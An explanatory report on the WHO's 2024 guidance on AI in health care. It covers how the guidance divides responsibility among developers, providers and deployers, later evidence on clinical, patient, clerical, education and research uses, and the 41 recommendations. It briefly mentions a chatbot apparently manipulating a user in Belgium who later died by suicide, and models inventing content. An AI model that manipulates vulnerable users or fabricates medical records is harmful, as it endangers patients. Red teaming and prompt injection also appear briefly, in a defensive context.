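# The WHO's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models in health

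## What the guidance is and how it assigns responsibility

On 18 January 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, published *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health: Guidance on large multi-modal models*. Large multi-modal models are the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The WHO wrote the guidance to help its member states weigh the benefits and difficulties of these models and draw up policies for building, selling and using them. It covers five uses in health care, from diagnosis to drug research, and makes 41 recommendations.

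The guidance is not binding on governments or companies. The WHO's news release, which the health-information forum HIFA reposted as *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* (2024), describes "over 40 recommendations for consideration" by governments, technology companies and others. The recommendations are loosely worded. For example, developers "should" pay their data workers a living wage, while governments "could" hold companies responsible for false content. A company must follow a recommendation only if a government writes it into law or a purchasing contract.

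The audience also includes both member states whose drug and device regulators have large staffs and others whose regulators can barely keep up with medicines. On the day of publication, Adam (2024) reported in *Medical AI could be 'dangerous' for poorer nations, WHO warns* that the agency was particularly concerned about people in lower-income countries. The drafters tried to word each recommendation to fit many legal systems, which partly explains why so few set a number, a deadline or a penalty.

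### What counts as a large multi-modal model

The WHO defines a large multi-modal model, or LMM, as a type of generative AI that accepts one or more types of data and can produce outputs of other types. Generative AI means algorithms that learn patterns from training data and use those patterns to make new text, images or video. An LMM might take in a chest X-ray and a typed question and return a written report.

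By the time the WHO was writing, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine. Most were for one or two tasks and had to be retrained on a different dataset to take on a new one. A large multi-modal model (LMM) can do tasks for which nobody explicitly trained it. Laws tend to call LMMs "general-purpose foundation models", and the WHO treats the two terms as interchangeable, but it noted in a footnote that nobody yet knew whether LMMs could accomplish a wide range of tasks for general purposes. Later models have resolved that doubt, since a single one now handles text, images, programming and mathematics.

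In *Large multi-modal models*, published in the *Croatian Medical Journal* a month after the guidance, Sonicki (2024) called the abbreviation LMM ambiguous and not fully accepted. To a statistician, "multimodal" describes a distribution with several peaks, whereas here it refers to kinds of data. Sonicki also thought that the WHO had defined AI as if it were the same as machine learning, which leaves out automated reasoning from logical rules, knowledge engineering and robotics. Sonicki regarded ChatGPT, the WHO's main example, as a large language model that would become an LMM only with a further type of data, such as the image input OpenAI added in GPT-4V.

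The criticism about ChatGPT is fair. The WHO describes large language models as "unimodal", because they take in and produce only text, and then counts them among the LMMs a paragraph later. This inconsistency has little practical effect, because the recommendations apply to general-purpose models used in health care whether or not they can process images such as X-rays. The narrow definition of AI also causes no problems, because all the systems the document covers learn from data. Sonicki criticized the terminology but judged the guidance useful and ahead of its time.

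### The 2021 principles and the making of the 2024 text

The WHO already had guidance on the ethics of AI for health, issued in June 2021. That document dealt with machine learning in several forms but did not examine generative AI, because its authors had seen no evidence that such models would be widely available so soon. ChatGPT then reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. The WHO decided to extend the older guidance and not to replace it, on the view that the six principles of 2021 still held:

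- protect autonomy, so that people stay in control of health systems and medical decisions;
- promote human well-being, human safety and the public interest, which obliges designers to meet regulatory requirements for safety, accuracy and efficacy;
- ensure transparency, "explainability" and intelligibility, with enough information published beforehand for a public debate;
- foster responsibility and accountability, including trained users and a way for people to seek redress;
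- ensure inclusiveness and equity, in poor countries as well as rich ones and without encoded bias against any group;
- promote AI that is responsive and sustainable, for the environment and workplaces as well as for health systems.

According to an annex, a group of 20 experts (the acknowledgements list 21) from all WHO regions met every two weeks for about four months to develop the extension. The group first mapped the likely uses of LMMs and their benefits and risks for users, and then the risks for health systems and societies. A literature search covered existing and expected uses and published criticism. The experts then chose a framework for assigning responsibility, debated the recommendations and settled the text by consensus. Rohit Malpani, a consultant, was the lead writer.

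The 2024 guidance was written quickly. The 2021 guidance had taken eighteen months of deliberation, according to the WHO's web page *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health*. The annex to the newer text describes no formal grading of evidence, and many of the 169 references are to newspapers, magazines and technology sites, often accessed between May and July 2023. There was perhaps not much else to cite on a technology a few months old. The members came mainly from universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations, and the list shows none affiliated with a company that trains such models. That protects the group's independence, but it also means that the people who know most about how developers work were not members.

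The WHO promised to update the guidance as the technology changed, but there is no sign that it has changed the content. The academic site BioDiritto, in *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* (2025), dates the LMM guidance to 2025, as do two journal articles from 2026, *Building bridges between public health and computer science departments in academia* and *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach*. None of the three cites a passage that differs from the January 2024 text. In May 2026 the WHO's own AI page still listed the guidance under its original title and did not mention a new edition. The WHO may still have reissued the guidance under a later date. The report that the WHO (2026) announced in September 2026 covers a different subject, the ethical review of health research that involves AI.

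### The value chain

The experts built the guidance around what they call a value chain, the series of decisions that leads from raw data and computing power to a tool in a clinic. A developer trains the model, a provider adapts it or builds it into a product, and a deployer offers or uses that product in health care. For each stage, the WHO considers which party is best placed to deal with a given risk, what that party can do, and what governments should require of it.

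"Provider" is a confusing term in a health document because most readers will take it to mean a doctor or a hospital. The WHO also uses it in that sense, listing "individual providers", meaning clinicians, among the deployers. From here on, "provider" means whoever adapts the model.

A tool that drafts replies to patients' messages shows how the scheme works. Several health systems in the United States were trying such a tool when the WHO wrote the guidance. The model reads the patient's message and a version of the medical record, then shows the doctor a draft. Suppose that a technology company trained the model, a software firm turned it into the drafting tool, and a hospital bought the tool.

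The technology company, as developer, chooses the training data, decides how to filter them, sets the terms of employment for the people who do the filtering, and runs any safety tests before release. The WHO therefore assigns it eight risks, including bias, breaches of privacy in the training data, false information, and the model's consumption of energy and water. It reasons that careful use later cannot undo the developer's decisions. If the training data contain little about patients in low-income countries, a hospital cannot fill the gap by reading the model's drafts attentively. The division of responsibility is less sharp than the WHO makes it, because a provider may correct some of the bias by training the model further on its own data. But the provider can correct only the bias it knows about, and it depends on the developer to disclose what the model was trained on and how often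 the model makes things up.

The software firm usually accesses the model through a programming interface and does not have its own copy. It can fine-tune the model on medical correspondence, connect it to the hospital's messaging system and records, or add components that force the output into an approved format. These choices determine what the tool is for. The firm also decides how much of the patient's record goes to the model and whether a doctor must open and approve each draft before it is sent. Letting a tired doctor send a draft with one click makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a computer's output and overlook errors that a person should have caught. The WHO lists this among the risks at this stage, along with manipulation of users, system-wide bias, false information and threats to the privacy of whatever people type in. The further the product departs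 from the original model in ways the developer cannot control, the heavier the firm's regulatory burden should be.

The hospital decides whether to use the tool, in which departments and for which patients, and it can switch the tool off. Some risk remains even if both companies have done their work well, because the model's responses are unpredictable and may change over time, and because staff may use the tool in ways that nobody foresaw. The hospital's responsibility therefore depends on what it knew. If the software firm had warned it that the drafts were unreliable in Spanish, and it still turned the tool on for Spanish-speaking patients, the WHO would hold the hospital accountable for the harm. The WHO also wants governments to require both companies to keep making disclosures after the sale, for as long as the tool is in use.

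How to divide responsibility between developers and everyone else was already a political dispute when the WHO's experts met. Large technology companies had lobbied European officials to regulate applications and leave the underlying models alone, arguing that oversight of the models would shift all the responsibility to developers. The experts partly agree, writing that it may not be fair to hold a developer responsible for every use of its model. But they consider it equally wrong to put all of it on parties who did not help build the model and may not understand its limits, since the companies with the most money and knowledge would then avoid responsibility. Under the guidance, a developer that wants to stay out of medicine can refuse to license its model for health products, and it can block medical questions or attach clear warnings to the answers. If it does neither, or if it agrees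 to a health product, it takes on duties that only a developer can fulfil.

The developer, provider and deployer are not always three separate parties. A doctor who pastes a patient's message into a public chatbot uses the developer's model directly, with no software firm in between to restrict what goes in or check what comes out. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own wards is both provider and deployer.

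A single company or national health system may also collect the data, train the model, build the drafting tool and offer it to patients itself, which the WHO calls vertical integration. Responsibility is then easier to assign, because the duties of all three stages fall on one organization, which cannot blame a supplier or a customer. But when the stages are separate, as in the example, the software firm has a commercial reason to demand test results from the developer, and the hospital has a reason to demand them from the software firm. In an integrated organization, no outside buyer makes these demands between stages, so the checking falls to regulators and independent auditors.

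### Who has to act

The guidance makes 41 recommendations, most of them addressed to governments. They appear in five lists, one at the end of each chapter on governance.

| List | Governments and public bodies | Developers | Deployers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Provision | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Deployment | 7 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Liability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| International rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
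| Total | 28 | 10 | 3 | 41 |

The grouping of recommendations by who should act on them is approximate. Two recommendations in the provision list, on transparency towards regulators and on the regulatory burden, don't name anyone. They are listed under governments here because only a government could carry them out. The recommendation on pay for data workers is addressed to developers but ends with a request to governments to raise labour standards. Public authorities share two items in the deployment list with universities, research funders and health services.

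No recommendation is addressed to providers alone, because the WHO bases its treatment of the provision stage on what governments should require before a product reaches patients. The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, a summary of the guidance, also gives governments the primary responsibility for setting standards. The software firm in the example would learn from the guidance what a regulator should ask of it, such as an impact assessment or proof that the tool performs as advertised. If the regulator asks for nothing, the firm has no recommendation of its own to follow, even though it decides how the tool handles a patient's record.

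## The five uses in health care, their risks and the evidence since

The WHO surveyed five uses of LMMs: clinical care, use by patients, clerical work, education and research. The risks it divides among developers, providers and deployers come from this survey. In 2023 most of these uses were pilots or proposals, and the WHO cautioned that many might never deliver the advertised benefits. Researchers have since tested some of them on thousands of patients, but evidence for others is still limited.

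### Diagnosis and clinical care

A model can scan a full medical record much faster than a doctor. The WHO therefore expected LMMs to suggest rare diseases in puzzling cases and to give a second opinion in routine ones, so that doctors don't overlook the obvious diagnosis.

In the most striking evidence from 2023, researchers gave a ChatGPT-powered chatbot 195 questions from an online forum, and independent evaluators preferred its answers to those of qualified doctors in nearly 80% of cases. The evaluators judged only the written answers and did not assess what happened to patients who followed them. In the American pilots that used models to draft messages, staff had to edit the drafts heavily. Several models had also passed the US medical licensing examination, but models failed tests whose material had never been online.

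The WHO's first concern was false answers. Developers train LMMs to produce text that looks like fact, so an invented answer reads like a correct one. The WHO cited a study in which models made something up between 3% and 27% of the time, even when summarizing a simple set of facts.

A much better test has since taken place in 16 clinics that Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs in and around Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the notes as the clinician types them and shows a red alert when something looks wrong or harmful, which the clinician can ignore.

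Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinician had the tool and for 2.0% of the others. Some clinics saw far more patients from one group than from the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a nearly identical tool. Fewer errors did not clearly lead to fewer failed treatments, perhaps because about 98% of patients did well either way. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credited the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, an important catch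 that would barely change the 14-day failure rate.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts. It rated 92% wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. So false answers are still a problem, although GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared and newer ones would probably do better.

The WHO also warns about biased data. Most health data come from rich countries, so a model asked to outline a treatment for a poor country's health ministry may describe one that only a rich country could deliver. Penda had instructed its model to follow Kenyan national guidelines, and the panel's ratings suggest that a provider can correct much of this bias. Bias between patients in the same clinic is harder to remove. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that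 supports the WHO's warning. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different social profiles but the same clinical details. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and mental health assessments six to seven times more often than was justified for patients labelled as LGBTQIA+. Larger models were no less biased.

The WHO feared automation bias, in which clinicians accept a model's errors, but in Kenya they more often set aside good advice. They followed the red alerts fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of these decisions unjustified, and since it had faulted only 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice, most of the unjustified decisions must have involved sound advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, which Artsi and colleagues also review, Goh and colleagues found that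 a model scored about 90% on its own but did not make the doctors who used it more accurate. Those doctors did tend to settle on a narrower list of diagnoses, which may be a mild form of automation bias.

Clinicians may also lose skills that they hand over to a computer, and then be unable to overrule it or to manage during a network failure. The WHO offered no measurements of this. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that did, published by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The study measured how often 19 experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection to 22.4% in the three months after. The software spots polyps on video and is not an LMM. A change in the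 mix of patients could also explain the drop, because the study only compared two periods.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped. The difference was not significant. The two studies leave the question open for colonoscopy, and neither shows whether doctors who consult an LMM every day get worse at reasoning through a diagnosis.

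The last clinical risk concerns consent. If a hospital builds a model into its records system and its doctors come to depend on it, patients who object may have to accept it or go without care. The Kenyan trial could not test this, because research assistants asked every patient for written consent before the consultation. Patients never saw the tool's screen, so many would not have known about the tool without that request.

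### Use by patients

People have looked up their symptoms online for two decades. The WHO expected LMMs to make this easier by explaining a condition in plain language, advising on how urgent it is, and finding clinical trials they could join. False answers are a greater risk here than in a clinic because most patients have no basis for challenging them.

The WHO also worried about care outside the health system. Regulators examine "clinical" products more closely than "wellness" products, and a chatbot that answers health questions fits neither category well. One example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. Users can connect wearable devices and upload laboratory results, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system whose researchers tested it. In the United States they can also link their medical records, according to the news report *ChatGPT Health fails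 to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. OpenAI says it can recommend how urgently to follow up with a clinician. That is very close to triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, which nurses or doctors ordinarily do.

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied details such as race, sex and reassurance from a relative. They collected 960 responses from the chatbot, which had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 52% of the responses to emergencies, it chose too low a level and told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made no such mistake in 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

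The 52% figure became the headline, but it rests on only 64 responses to four descriptions of two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The format of the test also matters, because the chatbot had to answer with a letter and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models, though not ChatGPT Health itself, on one version of each of the same four cases. With the original instructions, the models chose too low a level in 17% of responses. When they answered in their own words, the figure rose to 50%, but all of those answers told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring put in the same category as waiting up to 48 hours. The original test does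 show that ChatGPT Health could miss an emergency that depends on how an illness is progressing, but 52% is not a general error rate for health chatbots.

In real use a chatbot can ask questions, and this seems to help a lot. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom chatbot. The four versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. In 517 conversations with people who had reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the Google team found that the chatbot's list of five possible illnesses contained the right one more often than lists by doctors who read the same conversation (odds ratio 2.56). The doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. The study supports the WHO's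 hope that LMMs could explain symptoms, but it had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether people then got the right care sooner.

The WHO used "manipulation" to mean a chatbot persuading people to act against their own interests, which becomes easier if it adapts its manner to each user. Its main example was a person in Belgium with anxiety who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot. The WHO was also concerned that a suicidal person might turn to a chatbot that is not manipulative but offers no support. The evidence from ChatGPT Health supports this second concern. A banner with a link to a crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 additional descriptions of suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had. In another case, the banner always appeared when the description contained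 only symptoms, and never when it also included normal test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test for manipulation.

Their study did not examine privacy either. The WHO warned that companies may use what people type to improve their models, and that one LMM had already shown users parts of other people's chat histories. A leak from a product that collects laboratory results and medical records could expose more personal information.

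"Epistemic injustice", the least familiar item on the list, means wronging someone by dismissing or failing to understand what they know, in this case about their own body. Suppose that an autistic woman experiences pain as pressure or noise and describes it that way to a chatbot. If few people in the training data have described pain like that, the chatbot may not recognize it as pain and may suggest that she is stressed. She may then decide not to see a doctor, even though she had noticed something important. The finding that chatbots do better when they ask questions suggests a partial remedy, but Breda and colleagues did not look at whether it works for people whose descriptions are unusual.

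Two boxes in the guidance cover people who are poorly represented in the data. The one on disability warns that speech recognition may fail people with speech impairments, and that models may attach negative associations to words about disability. Later evidence supports the general point. Ji and colleagues, whose work Artsi and colleagues review, found that details such as disability and housing status changed models' answers even when irrelevant. Models were also up to 10 percentage points less accurate at matching under-represented patients to clinical trials, a task the WHO hoped they would help with.

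In its box on children, the WHO notes that data from adults may not apply to them and asks developers to state the ages in their training data. Children made up 38% of the patients in the Kenyan trial, and Agweyu and colleagues saw no sign that the tool's effect varied with age. But clinicians were using the tool on the children's behalf. The WHO found little evidence on how children fare when they consult a chatbot themselves.

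### Clerical and administrative tasks

Documentation took up between a quarter and a half of doctors' time and a fifth of nurses' time, according to a study cited by the WHO. LMMs could draft notes after a visit, fill gaps in records, translate, and put medical jargon into plain language. In 2023, the evidence that this saves time was largely anecdotal, such as one physician's report of gaining two hours a day.

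One main risk is that a model gets something wrong or invents it, and the next clinician to read the record takes the error as fact. The other is that a slight change in the prompt can produce a completely different record. The WHO advised against fully automating most of this work and argued that checking a draft would still take less effort than writing everything by hand.

Later evidence supports the warning about errors. In a study summarized by Artsi and colleagues, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 write discharge summaries for 100 emergency department visits. Only 33% were free of errors, 42% contained invented content and 47% left out clinically relevant information. Some summaries included follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may well do better, but a summary with an invented appointment still looks the same as an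 accurate one.

Results are better when a clinician stays involved. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot randomized trial in Japan by Takayama and colleagues, in which notes that clinicians wrote with a model were better in every respect than notes clinicians wrote alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. In the Kenyan trial, too, reviewers of 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to notes from clinicians who had AI Consult, although that tool comments on notes and does not write them. The median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it. Both trials support using LMMs to improve records, but neither shows the large time savings that were the main reason for wanting them.

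### Medical and nursing education

The WHO's case for using LMMs in education rested almost entirely on predicted benefits. A chatbot could play a patient with a rare disease or a disability, so that students could practise taking a history or explaining a treatment before seeing real patients. It could also adapt texts to each student and set out the reasoning behind an answer. But students may get used to deferring to the computer before they develop their own judgement, whereas qualified doctors who rely on a model can remember working without one. Students may also carry false information from a chatbot into practice.

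The closest evidence again comes from polyp detection. The seven inexperienced endoscopists in the study by Pedersen and colleagues found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they used the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment, the final figure was no different from the first. The software helped while it was on but had no measurable lasting effect on their skill, good or bad. The result depends mostly on four of the seven, because the others did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared endoscopists trained with and without such software and concluded that training with it improved later performance, but the comparison included only six people.

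This slightly reduces the concern about learned dependence for a visual skill. It is little evidence about a student who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis and reads its reasoning, because the software is then doing the thinking that the student is supposed to be learning. Simulated patients are a separate case, which neither study tested.

### Research and drug development

Researchers can use LMMs to summarize papers, analyse data, edit manuscripts and design new compounds. The guidance covers the risks in drug development only briefly, and the WHO left them to a separate publication. It is more specific about scientific writing, where a model may cite articles that do not exist and may weaken trust in peer review if reviewers use it to write their reports. By 2023 the World Association of Medical Editors had restricted authorship to humans, because authors have to answer for their work and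 a model cannot.

Two of the later studies on patient use employed LMMs in the research itself. Breda and colleagues used their chatbot's top diagnosis as a label for each of the 13,917 participants and compared the labels with over 500,000 days of data from wearable devices. This allowed them to study nearly 400 conditions, which would have cost far too much if doctors had made the diagnoses. But only 1,228 participants had reported a diagnosis from a health professional, so most of the labels could not be checked.

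Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a model rewrite the 60 patient descriptions in everyday language, with instructions not to add or remove any fact. A physician then compared each version with the original and found that eight had changed in content or urgency. In one, the model had added a statement that the patient had no laboratory results. The team replaced all eight. This supports the WHO's warning about invented content and shows that a human check can catch it, at least with 60 short texts. Checking 13,917 conversations in the same way would use up most of the time saved by using a model.

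In September 2026 the WHO published *Artificial Intelligence-related health research: ethics review and oversight*, which makes recommendations to researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers. Ethics committees usually see a study's plan before the study begins, so they are well placed to ask who will check a model's labels and who will be responsible for mistakes. They are less useful against invented references, which editors and reviewers have to find later in the manuscript.

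The WHO also predicted that LMMs would favour research from rich countries and lead scientists to overlook work from poorer ones, especially work in non-Latin scripts. It inferred this from what the models are trained on and did not test what they cite. The inference is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Subscription fees could add to the problem if scientists with little funding cannot afford the better models.

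## What developers, governments and health providers are asked to do

Of the WHO's 41 recommendations, 26 concern how companies develop models, how health services use them, and how countries should invest and cooperate. Nine of these 26 are for developers, 14 for governments and other public bodies, and three for deployers. The other 15 recommendations concern approval, audits and liability.

Almost all of the recommendations use the word "should". Only two use "consider": developers "shall consider" ethics training for programmers, and governments "should consider" having early models registered. The wording is less firm than it looks, because "should" often introduces a list of things that an organization "could" do. The WHO also used weaker verbs for some of the same measures earlier in the document. For example, it first wrote that governments "could" make developers deal with their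 energy and water use, then used "should" in the final list without explaining the change.

### Data

Developers should train models on data collected under best practices for data protection, keep the data up to date and suited to the places where the models may be used, and disclose what they trained the models on. Governments should have strong data protection laws that cover the development of LMMs and also protect what users type in.

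Developers were disclosing less when the WHO wrote its guidance. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of the training data, citing competition and safety. None of the ten leading developers scored on an index of 100 indicators came close to adequate transparency.

The WHO thought it possible that LMMs would never comply with Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. The law requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest". It also gives people the right to find out what data a company holds about them, to correct it and to have it erased. Developers had gathered personal details from the internet without asking, and they could not tell people whether their data had gone into a model. Erasure is hard because a trained model has no separate file on each person, and what it learned is spread across billions of numerical settings.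 A model may also invent facts about a real person. Regulators in Europe and Canada had opened investigations.

A strict reading of the recommendation on data collection would therefore exclude most of the models that hospitals were already trying, which the WHO did not call for. It noted that data protection authorities may hesitate to apply older laws aggressively to generative AI, and that several countries had already lifted temporary bans on chatbots. The recommendation is easier to follow for a new medical model trained on records from patients who consented. For such models, the WHO suggested smaller data sets, which are easier to check and require less energy, but warned that they also make individual patients easier to identify.

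Protecting what users type in is a separate problem, because even a lawfully trained model can leak a patient's details. For this reason, many large companies, including some that sell LMMs, had forbidden their employees to use them. In the United States, a doctor who pastes a patient's record into a public chatbot may be breaking health privacy law.

### Design

The WHO wants developers to consider ethics certification or training for programmers whose models could be used in health care, similar to what medical professionals already need. Developers should also involve patients, clinicians and researchers from the early stages, when designs are easier to change. The guidance says they could do this through "human oversight colleges", panels that include patient representatives. The idea came from David Gruson, an observer in the expert group, and the WHO cites only a personal communication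 for it. The guidance does not specify who would appoint the members or whether they could stop a product, so a developer could consult a panel and ignore its advice.

Two techniques are meant to uncover problems before release. In a "pre-mortem", the team imagines that the product has already failed and works backwards to find out why. The makers of the tool that drafts replies to patients might imagine that it told someone with chest pain to rest, then ask whether the tool missed the symptom or a tired doctor approved the draft unread. In red teaming, testers try to get a working model to produce unwanted output, such as a biased opinion. Developers cannot always fix the weaknesses they find. For example, the WHO knew of no solution to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model processes.

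The WHO asks developers to draw on consensus and best practice when they build ethical values into a design, including by disclosing that content is machine-made. It asks governments to require developers to tell users this and keep reminding them. The WHO feared that people would start treating plausible text as knowledge and give less weight to human expertise. In the message-drafting example, however, the user is the doctor, and the patient sees only the finished reply. The WHO addresses this in its discussion of staff training, where it expects health workers to tell patients when a model has contributed to their advice.

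Governments and international agencies should publish target product profiles, which describe the features they want in a product before anyone has built it. A health ministry could specify a model that works in local languages and follows national treatment guidelines. This gives developers a reason to build it, especially if the ministry intends to buy it. Governments should also consider requiring or rewarding the early registration of health models, which makes it harder for companies to hide a failed test or publish only the good results.

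### Well-defined tasks and interpretable models

The 2024 guidance asks developers to ensure that LMMs perform "well-defined tasks" accurately and reliably, and to be able to predict secondary outcomes. This is an odd demand to make of general-purpose models. The WHO took the wording from its 2021 guidance, which did not cover such models.

The recommendation makes most sense if "task" means what a specific product does. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, but a software firm can define a task such as "draft a reply to a patient's message for a doctor to check" and measure how often the drafts are wrong. The developer would then test the base model on the medical uses it can foresee and disclose the results. However, the recommendation is addressed to developers, while the provider, here the software firm, usually defines the task. A government that adopts the text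 could fix this by applying the recommendation to both.

The WHO says governments should require models to achieve certain outcomes, which "could include" predictability, interpretability, "corrigibility" (people's ability to correct the model), safety and cybersecurity. But it also says that companies cannot yet explain how LMMs make decisions. Developers still cannot explain this fully, so a government that required a full explanation would in effect ban LMMs from health care.

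The phrase "could include" leaves governments free to ask for less. The 2021 principles also call for AI to be explainable according to the capacity of the person receiving the explanation. A doctor needs to know which parts of the record the tool read, what it was tested on and where it tends to fail, but not every calculation. The WHO's training plan fits this reading, since the WHO wants clinicians to learn both how LMMs make decisions and the limits of what anyone knows about that. But such documentation does not show why a model gave a particular answer, and the reasons a model states may not be the real ones.

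*AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits* (van Kolfschooten, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that the WHO's ethical principles are aspirational without binding obligations and clear accountability. It calls for laws requiring developers to disclose a model's architecture, training data sources and safeguards. A government could write a disclosure rule much more easily than it could enforce "interpretability".

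### Data workers, energy and water

Data workers read violent and abusive material to remove it from training data. Many live in low- and middle-income countries, earn low wages and get no psychological help. The WHO asks developers to pay them a living wage, offer counselling and protect them from distress. It asks governments to extend labour standards to all data workers, so that companies that treat them well are not undercut. The WHO does not define a living wage. Developers often outsource this work, so the standard will help little unless it also applies to their contractors.

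The WHO was less worried about health workers' jobs. It cited an investment bank's estimate that LMMs would eliminate or degrade at least 300 million jobs across the economy, but it expected a shortage of 10 million health workers by 2030. Safe and effective models might help fill that gap.

The WHO says developers should take "all possible steps" to reduce energy consumption, and governments should require them to address their carbon and water footprints. According to estimates the WHO cites, one company used 3.4 gigawatt-hours to train a model over two months, as much as 300 American households use in a year. Training an early model took 700,000 litres of fresh water, and a conversation of 20 to 50 questions took about half a litre. These figures are for old models, so they are a poor guide to how much energy and water an answer uses today. The WHO treats this as a health issue because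 it expects climate change to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050.

Under the guidance, developers should take "all possible steps" to reduce energy use. Some of these steps are technical. For example, one company was testing a model made of 64 smaller networks that used only two for each task. The recommendation includes no limit or method of measurement, so a regulator could not check whether developers had followed it. It also leaves out water use, which companies measured and reported less than carbon emissions.

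### Corporate dominance and open models

Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to a study cited by the WHO. Companies spent more than $340 billion on AI worldwide in 2021, while US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion. Almost 70% of new doctoral graduates in AI went into industry in 2020, up from about 20% in 2004.

The danger in health is that a few companies decide which tools exist and how long they last. In 2023 a large technology company dismissed the team behind ESMFold, a model that predicts protein structures. The team had built a database of more than 600 million structures, and some people worried that the company would stop paying to run it. A hospital that depends on a commercial model faces a similar risk if the developer abandons it or updates it only for richer markets, especially if staff have lost the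 skills to work without it.

The WHO recommends that governments provide or fund computing power and data sets for public, private and non-profit developers, who would have to follow ethical principles in return for access. One precedent is BLOOM, a model with about 175 billion parameters (the numerical settings adjusted in training). About 1,000 academic volunteers built it with the company Hugging Face and others, using French government funding and $7 million of computing time. Public money on that scale could pay for a specialized medical model, but not one that rivals the largest commercial models.

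Governments should also encourage open-source LMMs, which outsiders can inspect and adapt. Governments should require wide access to any model built with public funding, and support open research in public facilities under controlled conditions. Open models let smaller organizations build their own tools at lower cost. They also let a hospital run a model on its own computers, so patients' records don't have to go to an outside company.

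The WHO was unsure how much open models would help. Most of those available in 2023 descended from a Meta model that leaked after a limited release, and large companies might stop releasing open models, though they have not done so yet. The WHO also noted that Meta's terms included restrictions that conflicted with open-source principles, and that people can misuse open models or remove their safeguards. Researchers had developed attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones. Access to an open model's code does not explain its answers, because the technology is the same "black box" as in closed models.

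### Deployers' duties and the WHO's own chatbot

The guidance asks deployers not to use a model in a setting where they know that bias or likely errors make it unsuitable. They should prominently disclose the risks and any errors that have harmed users, and in some circumstances they may have to suspend the product. They should also keep the model affordable and offer it in suitable languages. The WHO feared that subscriptions would make good models unaffordable for some people, and that poor people might have to rely on chatbots while wealthier people saw doctors.

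The WHO itself became a deployer on 2 April 2024, less than three months after publishing this guidance, when it launched SARAH (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health), a talking avatar that gave advice on healthy habits such as quitting smoking. OpenAI supplied the language model and Soul Machines, a New Zealand company, built the avatar.

The WHO tried to keep SARAH to suitable uses by having it decline questions on other subjects, including specific drugs, but this did not always work. *WHO unveiled a new AI-powered chatbot to provide basic health information* (Nix, 2024) reported that when asked about the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, SARAH answered that the drug was still in clinical trials, although US regulators had approved it in January 2023. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so SARAH also fell short of the recommendation to keep data up to date.

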